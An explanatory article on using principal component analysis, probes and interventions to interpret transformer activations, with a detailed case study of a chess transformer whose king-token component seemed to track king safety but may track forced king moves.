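# Principal component analysis of transformer activations and the risk of naming concepts from top-activating examples

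## How principal components and top-activating examples are used to name features

Principal component analysis is a statistical method for simplifying data in which each item has many measurements. It finds the directions along which the items differ most, so that two or three new numbers per item can often replace dozens or thousands of old ones. Pearson (1901) and Hotelling (1933) published the earliest work on it, and scientists now use it in fields from palaeontology to computer graphics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces its use on neural networks back to 1991, when Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

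Researchers now usually study transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and some chess programs. A researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs, records some of the numbers it computes along the way, finds the principal components of those numbers, and looks at the inputs that lie furthest out along each component. If those inputs have something in common, the researcher names the component after it.

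A name chosen from top-activating examples can be wrong, because the examples usually have many things in common and the researcher tends to notice the one they were looking for. For example, the top-ranked chess positions may all contain a tactical threat but rank highly because a king has to move. A broad property like this, which can drive the network's activations whatever concept is being studied, is a generic situational factor.

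### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in a chess model it can be a square or a piece. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often in the hundreds or thousands. The network then works through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to what is already there:

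vector after this layer = vector after the previous layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes internally for a given input, but here it usually means one token's vector at one layer. A 20-token sentence in a 12-layer model produces 240 such vectors, one per token per layer. Researchers therefore choose a layer and a set of tokens before they begin any statistical analysis. For example, the king's token on 10,000 chess boards will generally give different principal components than all the tokens on the same boards.

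Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron (one unit of the network, with one activation per token). Its activation is large on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that activation pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so features share neurons. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

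The structure of the residual stream is another reason to look beyond individual entries of an activation vector. In an MLP's hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from other directions. No operation does this in the residual stream, so a single entry is no more likely to have a meaning than a weighted sum of hundreds of entries.

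Such a mixture is a direction: a fixed set of weights, one for each entry. A vector's extent along a direction is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions and that this sum approximates how strongly the concept is present. The evidence is decent for some concepts, but there are counterexamples to the claim that the hypothesis holds for all of them. Most attempts to name a principal component still assume it, because a component is only a direction.

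### The computation, step by step

Take N activation vectors x₁, …, x_N, each with *d* entries.

1. Compute their average, m, and subtract it from every vector. This is centring.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, a *d* × *d* table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry. Off the diagonal it holds the covariances, which measure how far two entries rise and fall together.
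3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions u that C stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Scale each u to length one and sort by eigenvalue, largest first. The sorted directions are the principal components.
4. Compute each input's component score, s = u · (x − m). This is the input's position along the component, measured from the average input.
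5. Compute each component's explained variance, its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The first principal component is the direction v along which the scores vary most. The variance of the scores along v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix. To maximize it, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) writes v as a mixture of the eigenvectors of C with weights c₁, …, c_d. The squares of these weights add up to one because v has length one, so the variance, c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + c_d²λ_d, is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the maximum variance is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, reached by putting all the weight on the first eigenvector. Repeating the search among directions at right angles to the first component gives the second, and later components are found the same way, each at right angles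 to all the earlier ones. Scores on different components are uncorrelated.

The term "principal component" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, reserve it for the column of scores and call the entries of the direction "loadings". Machine-learning papers, such as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026), more often use it for the direction itself. Interpretability work also uses it this way.

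Here is an invented case small enough to check by hand: four inputs and a network with only two activations per input.

| Input | Activation vector | After subtracting the mean | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 | Length of activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 15) | (8, 6) | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| B | (4, 3) | (−8, −6) | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| C | (9, 13) | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 15.8 |
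| D | (15, 5) | (3, −4) | 0 | −5 | 15.8 |

The mean is (12, 9). The first activation has variance (64 + 64 + 9 + 9)/4 = 36.5, the second has (36 + 36 + 16 + 16)/4 = 26, and their covariance is (48 + 48 − 12 − 12)/4 = 18. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (36.5, 18) and (18, 26). Multiply it by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the result is (40, 30), which is 50 times the direction. Multiply it by (−0.6, 0.8) and the result is 12.5 times that direction. Those are the two components, with eigenvalues 50 and 12.5. The first explains 50/62.5, or 80 percent, of the variance and the second explains the other 20. Input A's score on the first component is 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 10. (Many programs divide by N − 1 in place of N, which changes neither the directions nor the percentages.)

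### What the method does not promise

The sign of a component is arbitrary. If (0.8, 0.6) solves the equation, so does (−0.8, −0.6), and which one a researcher gets depends on the software. A ranks highest with the first sign, and B with the second. A researcher who reads only the highest scores therefore sees only one end of the component, and the arbitrary sign determines which end. Ranking by absolute score avoids this but mixes the two ends in one list, although inputs at opposite ends may be unrelated.

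A high score also doesn't mean a long activation vector, because the score measures displacement from the average along one direction, and the average need not be at zero. B has by far the shortest vector in the table, but its score is as extreme as A's. C and D have vectors three times as long as B's and score zero. Without centring (step 1), the leading direction in this example stays the same, but the scores become 25, 5, 15 and 15, which nearly match the vector lengths, and the direction's apparent share of the total rises to 96 percent. Some analysts have reasons to skip centring, so it helps to check whether a given paper did.

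Principal component analysis requires its components to be at right angles, but a network's features may not be arranged that way. Barez and colleagues list this among the reasons the method may fit activations badly, noting that the underlying features correlate and partly overlap. Suppose a network encodes two unrelated features, equally strong, along directions 60 degrees apart. The first principal component will lie halfway between them and explain 75 percent of the variance, and the second will be the contrast between them and explain 25 percent. Neither feature's own direction will be among the components. The inputs that score highest on the first component will be those where both features are strong, so any single name for them will be at best half right. The analysis also cannot produce more components than the vector has entries, which is a serious limit if the superposition hypothesis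 is correct.

The assumption that matters most for naming is that the directions with the largest variance are the interesting ones. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) states explicitly that this is an assumption and gives the example of a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras at odd angles. Each frame yields six numbers, although the ball moves along a single line. Principal component analysis can recover that line because the motion is large and the measurement noise is small. Researchers can't be sure that the assumption holds in a transformer. The largest variation in the activations may come from an uninteresting property of the input, and the network may base its output on a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

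Variance depends on scale as well. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that components change when a variable's units change, which is why analysts often divide each variable by its standard deviation first. In the example above, multiplying the first activation by ten for all four inputs makes the first component almost coincide with the first axis and explain over 99 percent of the variance, even though the inputs are the same. Activations have no units, but training doesn't keep them all on a common scale.

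### From a component to a name

Statisticians named principal components long before anyone tried to do so for transformers, and their method is easier to defend. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8 percent of the variance. Its nine loadings all have the same sign, so it amounts to a weighted average of all the measurements, and they name it "overall size". Large teeth appear on the negative side of their plot, but the sign of a component is arbitrary. The second component contrasts the three length measurements with the six height and width measurements, and they interpret it as an aspect of shape. These names come from the loadings, which are meaningful because a person chose to measure length, height and width.

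Nobody chose what the 37th entry of a residual stream should measure. Its loading tells the reader nothing, so the researcher turns from the variables to the inputs:

1. Score every input in the dataset on the component.
2. Sort by score, or by absolute score.
3. Read the top of the list, typically ten or twenty inputs.
4. Write down what they share. That is the name.

The inputs at the top of the list are the top-activating examples, and the same procedure works for a neuron or any other direction. It takes little effort, needs no labels, and can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the simplest way to describe what makes part of a network activate, but they insist that it produces hypotheses that still need testing. They also say that treating hypotheses as conclusions has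 been common in the field.

A researcher who names a component from its twenty top-activating examples has read very little of the data. Ten thousand chess boards with one token per square give 640,000 activation vectors, and twenty of those are about 0.003 percent. If the scores followed a bell curve, all twenty would lie about four standard deviations or more above the average. Whatever they share describes the far tail of the component. The name is an extrapolation for the other 99.997 percent of the vectors, including the mid-range ones that the network processes most of the time.

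The list also shows only a correlation. Suppose that all twenty boards show a king in check and leave the player a single legal move. "Check" and "only one reply" then fit equally well, and reading the boards more carefully will not settle which name is right. Boards with only one of the two properties could settle it, such as checks that allow several replies or positions without check that allow only one legal move, but the top of the list may not contain any.

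Sharkey and colleagues add two complaints that I would rank above the others, if only because they are hard to guard against even with care. People reading the top-activating examples may project their own concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. The procedure also often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. If a random direction would also have produced a tidy name, the name is weak evidence that the component corresponds to anything the network computes with.

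### Precision and recall

Precision and recall help measure how well a name fits. Precision is the share of the top examples that fit the name, and recall is the share of all inputs fitting the name that score above a stated cutoff.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 chess positions, of which 1,000 are checks, and a researcher names a component "check" because 18 of its 20 highest-scoring positions are checks. Precision in the top 20 is 90 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from a random draw. But if only 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring positions are checks, precision at that cutoff is 30 percent. Recall is also 30 percent, because the other 700 checks score below the cutoff. The component is related to check but is a poor check detector, which the researcher could not tell from the top 20 alone.

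Reading top-activating examples gives an estimate of precision at the extreme end but no information about recall. Measuring recall requires collecting inputs that fit the concept, without looking at their scores, and then checking how they score. The precision estimate also has to be compared with the property's base rate. If 80 percent of all positions have some property, about sixteen of any twenty drawn at random will have it, so finding it in sixteen of the top twenty is no better than chance. Generic situational factors are often common, so the base rate matters more than usual for them.

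### Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and interventions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the amount of feature activity. The set usually has several times more features than the vector has entries, and the feature directions need not be at right angles, so the method avoids two of the limits of principal component analysis.

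Researchers and automated pipelines still name these features largely from top-activating examples, so the naming problem remains. Recall can also fail in a way specific to this method. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. The S feature's top examples could all still start with S, so checking them would not reveal the gap.

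A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains on labelled examples to predict a concept from activations. Unlike the naming procedure, probing starts with a chosen concept and finds a direction for it, so a probe is useful for checking whether a named component misses inputs that contain the concept. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but the network may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting another property that is correlated with the labels.

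In an intervention, a researcher removes, scales or replaces an activation while the model runs to see how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher takes activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", inserts them while the model processes the same prompt about France, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If an input has score s on a principal component u, subtracting s·u from its activation vector moves it to the average on that component without changing its other scores. In the worked example, this changes A's vector from (20, 15) to (12, 9).

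If editing an activation vector along a component changes the output in the way the component's name predicts, that supports the name in a way no list of examples can. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. An edited vector can also be unlike anything that occurred in training, in which case odd behaviour may be caused by the edit itself and be only weak evidence about the concept.

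## A chess transformer's king token and the forced king move

One researcher ran into the naming problem while looking for king safety in a chess transformer. King safety is a player's judgement of how exposed a king is to attack, now or a few moves later. It depends on things like the pawns in front of the king, the open lines leading to it and the enemy pieces nearby.

The transformer takes a chess position and assigns a probability to each move. Every piece has its own token, and the king's token has 128 entries. The researcher didn't know in advance whether such a token would contain the piece's available moves, tactical patterns such as a double attack, lasting features such as a passed pawn, or abstract judgements such as which side has the initiative. King safety is one of these abstract judgements, and the king's token seemed a natural place to look for it.

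The researcher computed the principal component of the king token's activations and looked at the positions with the largest absolute scores. In all of them, the king was in check from heavy pieces (queens or rooks). A king in check is under attack, and the player must respond at once. "King safety" would have been an easy name for the component, since a king attacked by a queen is unsafe.

But the researcher noticed that the king had to move in these positions. A network that predicts moves has to represent which piece will move next, so a large activation on the token of a piece that must move is unsurprising, even if the network doesn't represent king safety. The researcher concluded that the list was not evidence of a subtle concept, was disappointed, and dropped the project for eight months.

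The list of top-activating boards cannot establish that the component represents king safety, because forced king moves are a simpler explanation that fits every board on it. This conclusion requires no further data. But the claim that forced king moves explain the scores is a hypothesis drawn from the same list, so it needs testing just as much as the king-safety interpretation.

### Shrinking the king token

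The researcher later intervened on the king token as it left the last transformer block, just before the layer that computes the move probabilities, by dividing all 128 entries by ten. In most positions where a king move had started with a probability above 10 percent, the probability fell below 1 percent. Dividing by 100 lowered it further. Setting the token to zero made little additional difference, as one would expect, since a vector at one hundredth of its size is already almost zero.

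So the network's preference for king moves depends heavily on the king token. But dividing the whole vector by ten doesn't test the principal component, because it also shrinks whatever the other 127 components represent. Testing the component would require removing only the input's score along it, then comparing the effect with that of removing equally large amounts along random directions.

The researcher found three kinds of positions in which the probability of a king move fell much less and stayed above 1 percent.

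- **The king was in check and had to move.** The researcher's explanation is that no other legal move existed.
- **The king was the player's only remaining piece.** Again, nothing else could move.
- **Castling was a very natural move.** Castling moves the king and a rook together. Its probability often dropped by no more than about half, and often stayed above 20 or 30 percent.

The first two exceptions are hard to interpret without knowing how the program treats illegal moves. Some chess programs delete illegal moves before they compute probabilities. In such a program, the king's moves would add up to 100 percent in these positions whatever the king token contained, so we could learn nothing from the intervention. If the program doesn't delete them, the result would mean that the tokens of the other pieces, or of the empty squares, keep the probabilities of illegal moves low on their own.

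The researcher suggested that the rook token, which the intervention left alone, must contribute half of the probability of castling. The rook token probably does contribute, but we can't infer its share from the size of the drop, because tokens contribute to the raw scores of moves, and probabilities depend nonlinearly on those scores. Halving a castling move's raw-score lead over the alternatives could take its probability from 98 percent to 88, or from 88 to 73, depending on the size of the lead. Scaling the rook token alone, and then both tokens together, would be a better test.

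Castling could also help in naming the component, because it is a king move that players choose freely and cannot make while in check. If castling positions had extreme scores on the component, that would favour "the king is about to move" over any name involving danger. The researcher reports how the intervention affected castling probabilities but not how castling positions scored on the component.

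### Reading the 128 entries one at a time

The researcher also ranked positions by single entries of the king token, again by absolute value. The first entry was most extreme when a queen gave check along a diagonal from the upper left of the board. Many other entries seemed to respond to particular checks. Some had different patterns in their top positions: an enemy knight one move away from giving check, a black recapture, a king on h2, or a king standing in the way of a protected black pawn. Each pattern appeared in most, but not all, of the top positions for its entry.

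These readings are more specific than "king safety", which makes them easier to test. A short program could label every position in the dataset by whether it has a "queen check along a diagonal from the upper left" and measure how well the entry separates positions with the check from those without it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) comes closer to this, since it includes a rule-based check of its features as well as two top-activating boards for each. The king-token readings are based only on the top boards. They also concern single entries, which have no special status in a residual stream, so Sharkey and colleagues' worry about arbitrary directions applies. A simple control would be to draw 128 random directions, mix them with the 128 entries, and have someone name them all without knowing which is which.

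The patterns at the highest and lowest values of an entry were usually unrelated. The tenth entry was a partial exception, with knight checks at its positive end and knights that could give check on the next move at its negative end. Other entries paired a queen check with a knight check, or a rook check with a queen check. The researcher noticed that the two patterns in a pair would seldom occur on the same board, and suggested that this might be true in general of patterns sharing an entry. This is reasonable, since a network could reuse one number for two patterns that rarely coincide. But most pairs of very specific chess patterns rarely coincide, so the idea needs a comparison between how often the paired patterns occur together and how often randomly chosen ones do.

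Many of the 128 entries were strongly correlated, and the leading principal component tends to capture whatever makes correlated entries vary together. As an invented example, suppose each entry had variance 1 and every pair had a correlation of 0.3. The largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 127 × 0.3 = 39.1, so the first component would explain 31 percent of the variance, compared with an average of 0.8 percent per component. A broad property of the position is more likely than a subtle one to be this shared influence, and a property that is easy to compute can dominate the variance for similar reasons.

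The most extreme activations also occurred on boards with few pieces, while the values closest to zero came from crowded middlegames. The researcher tentatively suggested that the token's vector might have about the same length on every board, so each of the few notable details on an emptier board gets a larger share of it. Whatever the cause, the number of pieces is another generic situational factor. It is also related to the forced king move, because a player with few pieces has fewer ways to block a check or capture the attacker.

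### Missing numbers and controls

The researcher presented all this as a small side project, and the write-up leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge it. It doesn't include the number of positions the researcher analysed, inspected as top examples or used in the intervention, or the share of variance the component explains. That share matters because a component that explains 4 percent of the variation in the king token could have the same top-20 list as one that explains 60 percent, but only the second would describe most of how the token changes from board to board.

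The base rate of check is also missing, though it probably matters less here than elsewhere. If 5 percent of positions were checks, ten checks in a row would be almost impossible by chance, so the component is very likely related to check, but it is unclear how.

The intervention also has no control. Dividing the king token by ten might disturb the network's output in general, in which case the drop in king moves would be only one of many effects. To rule this out, the researcher could have divided another piece's token by ten and checked whether that piece's moves became less likely while king moves did not.

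### Why certainty could enlarge activations

The researcher assumes that a piece that must move will have large activations. A plausible mechanism for this can be inferred from how such networks usually work, but the study doesn't measure it.

A move-predicting network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every move. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. With two options whose logits are a and b, the probability of the first is p = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Rearranging gives the gap between the logits:

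a − b = ln(p/(1 − p))

| Probability p | Logit gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |

Raising the king move's probability from 90 percent to 99.9 percent more than triples the logit gap. If the last layer is linear, the gap is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The weights are the same for every position, so a wider gap requires activations further along the direction that favours a king move. More alternatives also widen the required gap. If the king move competes with 30 other moves that all have the same logit, its lead over each must grow by ln 30, or 3.4, which brings the gap at 99.9 percent to 10.3.

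Training has the same effect. The usual loss is −ln p for the correct move, and its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − p). If players always move the king in some type of position, the slope never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, but more and more weakly. If they move the king 60 percent of the time in another type of position, the pushes to widen and narrow the gap balance at 0.4.

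Principal component analysis then magnifies the difference, because variance depends on squared distances. A signal of size *a* that is present in a share *q* of positions and zero elsewhere has variance *q*(1 − *q*)*a*². A forced-move signal of size 6.9 in 5 percent of positions contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 47.6, or about 2.3, while a signal of size 2 in half of all positions contributes only 1. A rare property can therefore define the first principal component if the network predicts its consequences with enough confidence.

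The account weakens if the program removes illegal moves before the softmax. When only one move is legal, it gets a probability of 1 whatever its logit is. The loss and its slope are then zero, so these positions provide no training signal to enlarge the king token, even though the king's move is certain. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine with a transformer network, as assigning probabilities only to legal moves. For such a network, the account applies only where the player has other legal moves but the king move is clearly best.

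Normalisation also weakens the idea that certainty makes the vector longer. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed spread. A 128-entry vector then has a length of √128, about 11.3, before any learned adjustment. Certainty can turn this vector towards the king-move direction but cannot lengthen it. Leela normalises after each residual connection. Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves, normalises its final state just before computing move scores, according to *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

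Dividing the king token by ten had a large effect, so there was probably no layer normalisation between that point and the move scores. Layer normalisation produces the same spread whatever the scale of its input, so it would have almost completely undone the division. There could still have been one just before the division, as the last operation of the final block.

Even without masking or normalisation, only the difference between logits matters. The network could reach a gap of 6.9 by using the other pieces' tokens to lower the scores of all their moves, while the king token stayed at an ordinary size. The exceptions in the intervention would fit this explanation, provided the program didn't delete illegal moves.

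If this account is right, component scores should rise with ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of all king moves, even when the king is in no danger. Plotting the scores against ln(p/(1 − p)) for quiet positions would be an easy test.

### How every top example can fit the wrong name

In an invented dataset of 10,000 positions, the king must move in 5 percent of them, and the component tracks only that. The king is in danger in all of those positions and in 10 percent of the rest, so a list of top-activating examples can mislead a reader into thinking the component tracks danger to the king.

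| | King in danger | King not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| King must move | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| King need not move | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,450 | 8,550 | 10,000 |

All of the top 500 positions, including the top 20, show a king in danger. The base rate is only 14.5 percent, so the association is real and very strong. The name "king in danger" has perfect precision at every cutoff down to the 500th position, but the component catches only 500 of the 1,450 dangerous positions, a recall of 34 percent.

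Reading a longer list would not help much here, because the first 500 boards all fit the wrong name. The error shows up in the list only after those boards, where the share of dangerous positions drops abruptly to 10 percent. The researcher can also find the error by setting aside the 500 forced positions, since the component's scores on the other 9,500 have no relation to danger.

The recall figure depends on how many positions without a forced king move are dangerous. If only 2 percent of them were, recall would be 72 percent and the wrong name would do little harm. If 30 percent were, recall would be 15 percent. The top of the list would look the same in all three cases.

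### Check and the forced king move

Being in check and having to move the king are different properties that are easy to confuse. A player in check can move the king, capture the checking piece with another piece, or block the check. The king has to move only if the player can neither capture nor block. This always happens in a double check, where two pieces attack the king at once and no single capture or block deals with both. Queens and rooks often give check from several squares away, which leaves room for a block, so a list of their checks may include positions where the king does not have to move. A program that generates legal moves could have confirmed the researcher's reading of each board.

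A king can also be forced to move without being in check, if the player has no other piece that can legally move. The lone king, the second exception in the intervention, is an example.

Crossing the two properties gives four types of position. The examples here are invented, and White is to move in each.

| | King must move | Another piece can move |
|---|---|---|
| Check | White: king g1, pawns f2, g2 and h3. Black: king g8, rook e1. The only legal move is king to h2. | The same position with a white bishop added on b5, which can block the check on f1. |
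| No check | White: king g1, pawn h4. Black: king g8, pawn h5. The pawns block each other, so only the king can move. | The position with the bishop, but with the black rook on a8, where it attacks nothing near the king. |

A researcher could collect several hundred positions of each type and compare their average scores on the component, choosing the sign so that the original top positions score high. The candidate names predict different patterns:

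| What the component tracks | Check, king must move | Check, another piece can move | No check, king must move | No check, another piece can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | High | High | Low | Low |
| Forced king move | High | Low | High | Low |
| Only checks that force the king to move | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Probability of a king move | High | Varies | High | High when castling is likely |
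| King in danger | High | High | Usually low | High when the king is exposed |

A check that forces the king to move should score high under all five names, and according to the researcher, every position on the original list contained such a check.

The comparison has to control for the number of pieces, because positions without check in which only the king can move come mostly from endgames, and the most extreme activations in the king token came from sparse boards. One could use only endgames for all four types, or use pairs of positions that differ by a single piece, like the two check positions in the table. There, the added bishop leaves the king in check, but the king no longer has to move. If the component score barely changes between the two, that is evidence against the forced-move explanation.

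Controls of this kind have changed the interpretation of other chess networks. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a placebo direction had a larger effect than the direction under study. After purpose-built tests, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* reinterpreted an apparent fork detector as a more general grader of knight moves.

### Probe evidence on king safety

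A chess transformer could represent king safety along a later component, in another token or at an earlier layer, so the top-activating list doesn't rule out such a representation. Researchers can look for it directly with linear probes.

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes on Maia-2 for 172 chess concepts, including king danger, which they define as the opponent attacking at least five of the squares next to the king. They defined it separately for each side, so it counts as two of the 172. For each concept, they collected up to 5,000 positions that fit the definition and an equal number that did not. They trained on 70 percent of the positions, tested on 20 percent, and used the rest to choose settings. They repeated this for both of Maia-2's transformer blocks and for 11 player ratings, since Maia-2 predicts different moves for players of different strength.

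Averaged over all concepts, the probes were 96.0 percent accurate after the first block and 95.9 percent accurate after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the player rating, and the results for king and queen safety followed the same pattern. The averages are weak evidence about king danger, because 128 of the 172 concepts concern threats to a piece on one specific square. Jiao and colleagues plot the king-danger accuracy as a curve but do not report the figures.

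The test could in principle rule out forced king moves as the explanation, which the king-token study could not. In the invented dataset above, a probe that detected only forced king moves would find 34 percent of the dangerous positions and flag none of the safe ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its accuracy would be about 67 percent, so a probe with accuracy above 90 percent would need more information than whether a king move was forced. But this calculation depends on the invented overlap between danger and forced moves, and Jiao and colleagues describe no control that separates king danger from check or from a forced king move.

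Their definition also differs from what chess players mean by an unsafe king. A king in the corner has only three neighbouring squares, so it never counts as being in danger, even when it is about to be checkmated. A king elsewhere on the edge, where castled kings usually stand, has five, and the opponent must attack all of them for it to count. In the invented position with the rook on e1, White is in check and has one legal move, but the position doesn't count as dangerous because the rook attacks at most two of the squares around the king. A probe that predicts this label well detects kings with many attacked squares around them, but it may not detect king safety in a wider sense.

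The structure of Maia-2 also limits the comparison with the king-token study. Each of its tokens is a feature map covering the whole board, so it has no king token, and the probes read an average over all eight tokens. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, also trained the network on extra labels, including the list of legal moves, the piece the human player moved, and whether the move gave check. The network therefore had to learn explicitly which piece will move next, and a king-danger probe could use that information wherever it correlates with king danger. Training and testing the probe only on positions without check would remove much of this shortcut.

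A probe can also succeed because the concept is easy to read from the board itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which applied probes to a chess network that is not a transformer, included two controls for such problems. The first was the same kind of probe trained on the network's raw input. The second was a probe trained to predict random numbers, which measured how well a probe with thousands of inputs could appear to perform when there was nothing to learn. If a probe on the raw board predicted king danger as well as a probe on Maia-2's activations, high accuracy on the activations would be little evidence of what Maia-2 computes.

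The choice of layer may matter for strategic concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed an 18-layer chess transformer for six concepts, such as control of the centre and well-placed knights. Probe accuracy reached about 85 percent in the early layers and typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. King safety was not one of the six, but if it behaves similarly, the output of the last block, where the researcher did the later king-token work, would be a poor place to look for it. The rule-based concepts in Maia-2 showed no such decline, but that network has only two transformer blocks.

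Sandmann and colleagues deliberately avoided probes when they studied king safety in Leela. They turned the intermediate state after each layer into move probabilities. For each layer, they then averaged how much every legal move would change a king-safety score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, weighting each move by its probability. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, while later layers gave increasing weight to the safety of the player's own king.

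This measure largely avoids the problem of the forced move. If a position has only one legal move, that move has a probability of 1 at every layer, so the average change is the same at every layer. If the king must move but can go to several squares, the layers can differ only in the probabilities they assign to those squares. The shift towards king safety must therefore come from positions with more than one legal move.

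They then estimated the direction in activation space that most increased the network's preference for king safety, and did the same for three related concepts, including the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations along these directions while the network solved chess puzzles. Reducing the emphasis on the player's own king safety improved the results, as did similar changes for the other three concepts. The largest gain came from reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats, which raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. Random directions of the same size did much worse. Sandmann and colleagues caution that Stockfish's scores are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, so the result is stronger evidence that Leela favors safe-looking moves than that it has a king-safety feature like the one the king-token researcher was looking for.

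## Checks, forks and pins in other chess networks

The king-token interpretations relied only on top-activating boards. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg started with 30 sparse-autoencoder features that an automated test had already identified as check detectors, and found that "in check" was still an incomplete name for them.

### The check features in ChessGPT

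ChessGPT is an eight-layer transformer that reads a chess game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character, and predicts the next character. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained 500 sparse autoencoders on its residual stream after layer 6, looking only at the full stop before each of White's moves. By their metrics, 30 of the 4,096 features in one autoencoder perfectly classified whether the player to move was in check. Kutasov and Steinberg later spent five days on this autoencoder and warn that their code may contain bugs.

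A "perfect classifier" in this sense can miss most checks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Karvonen's team reconstructed the board. They kept every feature whose precision on training games was at least 0.95, then predicted a board property in new games whenever any of the kept features activated. A feature can pass that test while activating on only a small share of checks, with other features covering the rest. Kutasov and Steinberg reported the same pattern to a reader who had asked about automated naming. Many of the features they studied activate only on checks but miss many of them.

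The gap is easy to overlook because check is rare. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 positions contains 500 checks, and a feature activates on 50 of those checks and on nothing else. A researcher compares those 50 with 50 random positions where the feature is inactive, about two of which will be checks. "Active when the player is in check" then describes about 98 of the 100 positions correctly, although the feature misses 90 percent of checks. Kutasov and Steinberg warn that this kind of sampling would make "is in check" look like a great classifier.

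Scores for the whole board show the same difference between one feature and many. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their high-precision features, but only 0.48 on coverage, which measures how well single features classify each board property. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both. When random weights replaced ChessGPT's trained ones, the autoencoders' scores fell to 0.01 for reconstruction and 0.11 for coverage, so the features reflect something that ChessGPT learned. A control at layer 1 was less reassuring, because probes find little information about the board there, yet reconstruction still reached 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted. Many pieces stay on those squares for a long time, so a feature that tracks little more than how far the game has progressed could presumably predict much of the board.

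Kutasov and Steinberg found a different kind of generic situational factor in the notation. They sorted the characters of 100 games into seven categories, including full stops, piece letters, column letters and the "x" that marks a capture. For each feature, they took all activations above 20 percent of its maximum and measured how many fell into one category. By this measure, almost half of the features each belonged to a single category. Such a feature may do little more than track position in the text. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore believe that many of the 30 check features don't affect the prediction after a full stop, the only place where Karvonen's team had used the model.

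Some features had narrower names than "check". To find these names, Kutasov and Steinberg wrote code that recorded, for every strongly activating board, where the king stood, which piece attacked it and from which direction. They kept any description that applied to most of a feature's boards. One feature responded to knight checks, one to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and two to a rook or queen attacking from above. Another responded to a bishop or queen attacking from the upper left, much like an entry of the king's vector in *the king token*, the study of the forced king move. Almost all of these features also activated strongly on a few boards that didn't fit their descriptions.

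### Raising the features and deleting the "+"

To test whether ChessGPT uses the 30 features, Kutasov and Steinberg set all of them to 30 percent of their maximum activation while the model ran, and corrected for the autoencoder's approximation error. The logit of "K", the letter that begins a king move, rose sharply in positions with and without check.

This is good evidence that the features affect the output. But "the king is about to move" predicts the same rise as "the player is in check", so the result doesn't distinguish the two names any better than the list of boards did in the king-token study. It would be more informative to test whether blocks and captures of the checking piece also become more likely, because only "in check" predicts that. Kutasov and Steinberg suggest a similar test. If a feature represents an attack from above, raising it should make the king leave its column.

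The intervention also raised the logits of characters that cannot occur at that point in the notation. Kutasov and Steinberg attribute this to features that belong to other parts of the text. They don't report raising 30 unrelated features by the same amount, which would have shown how much of the effect on "K" was specific to check.

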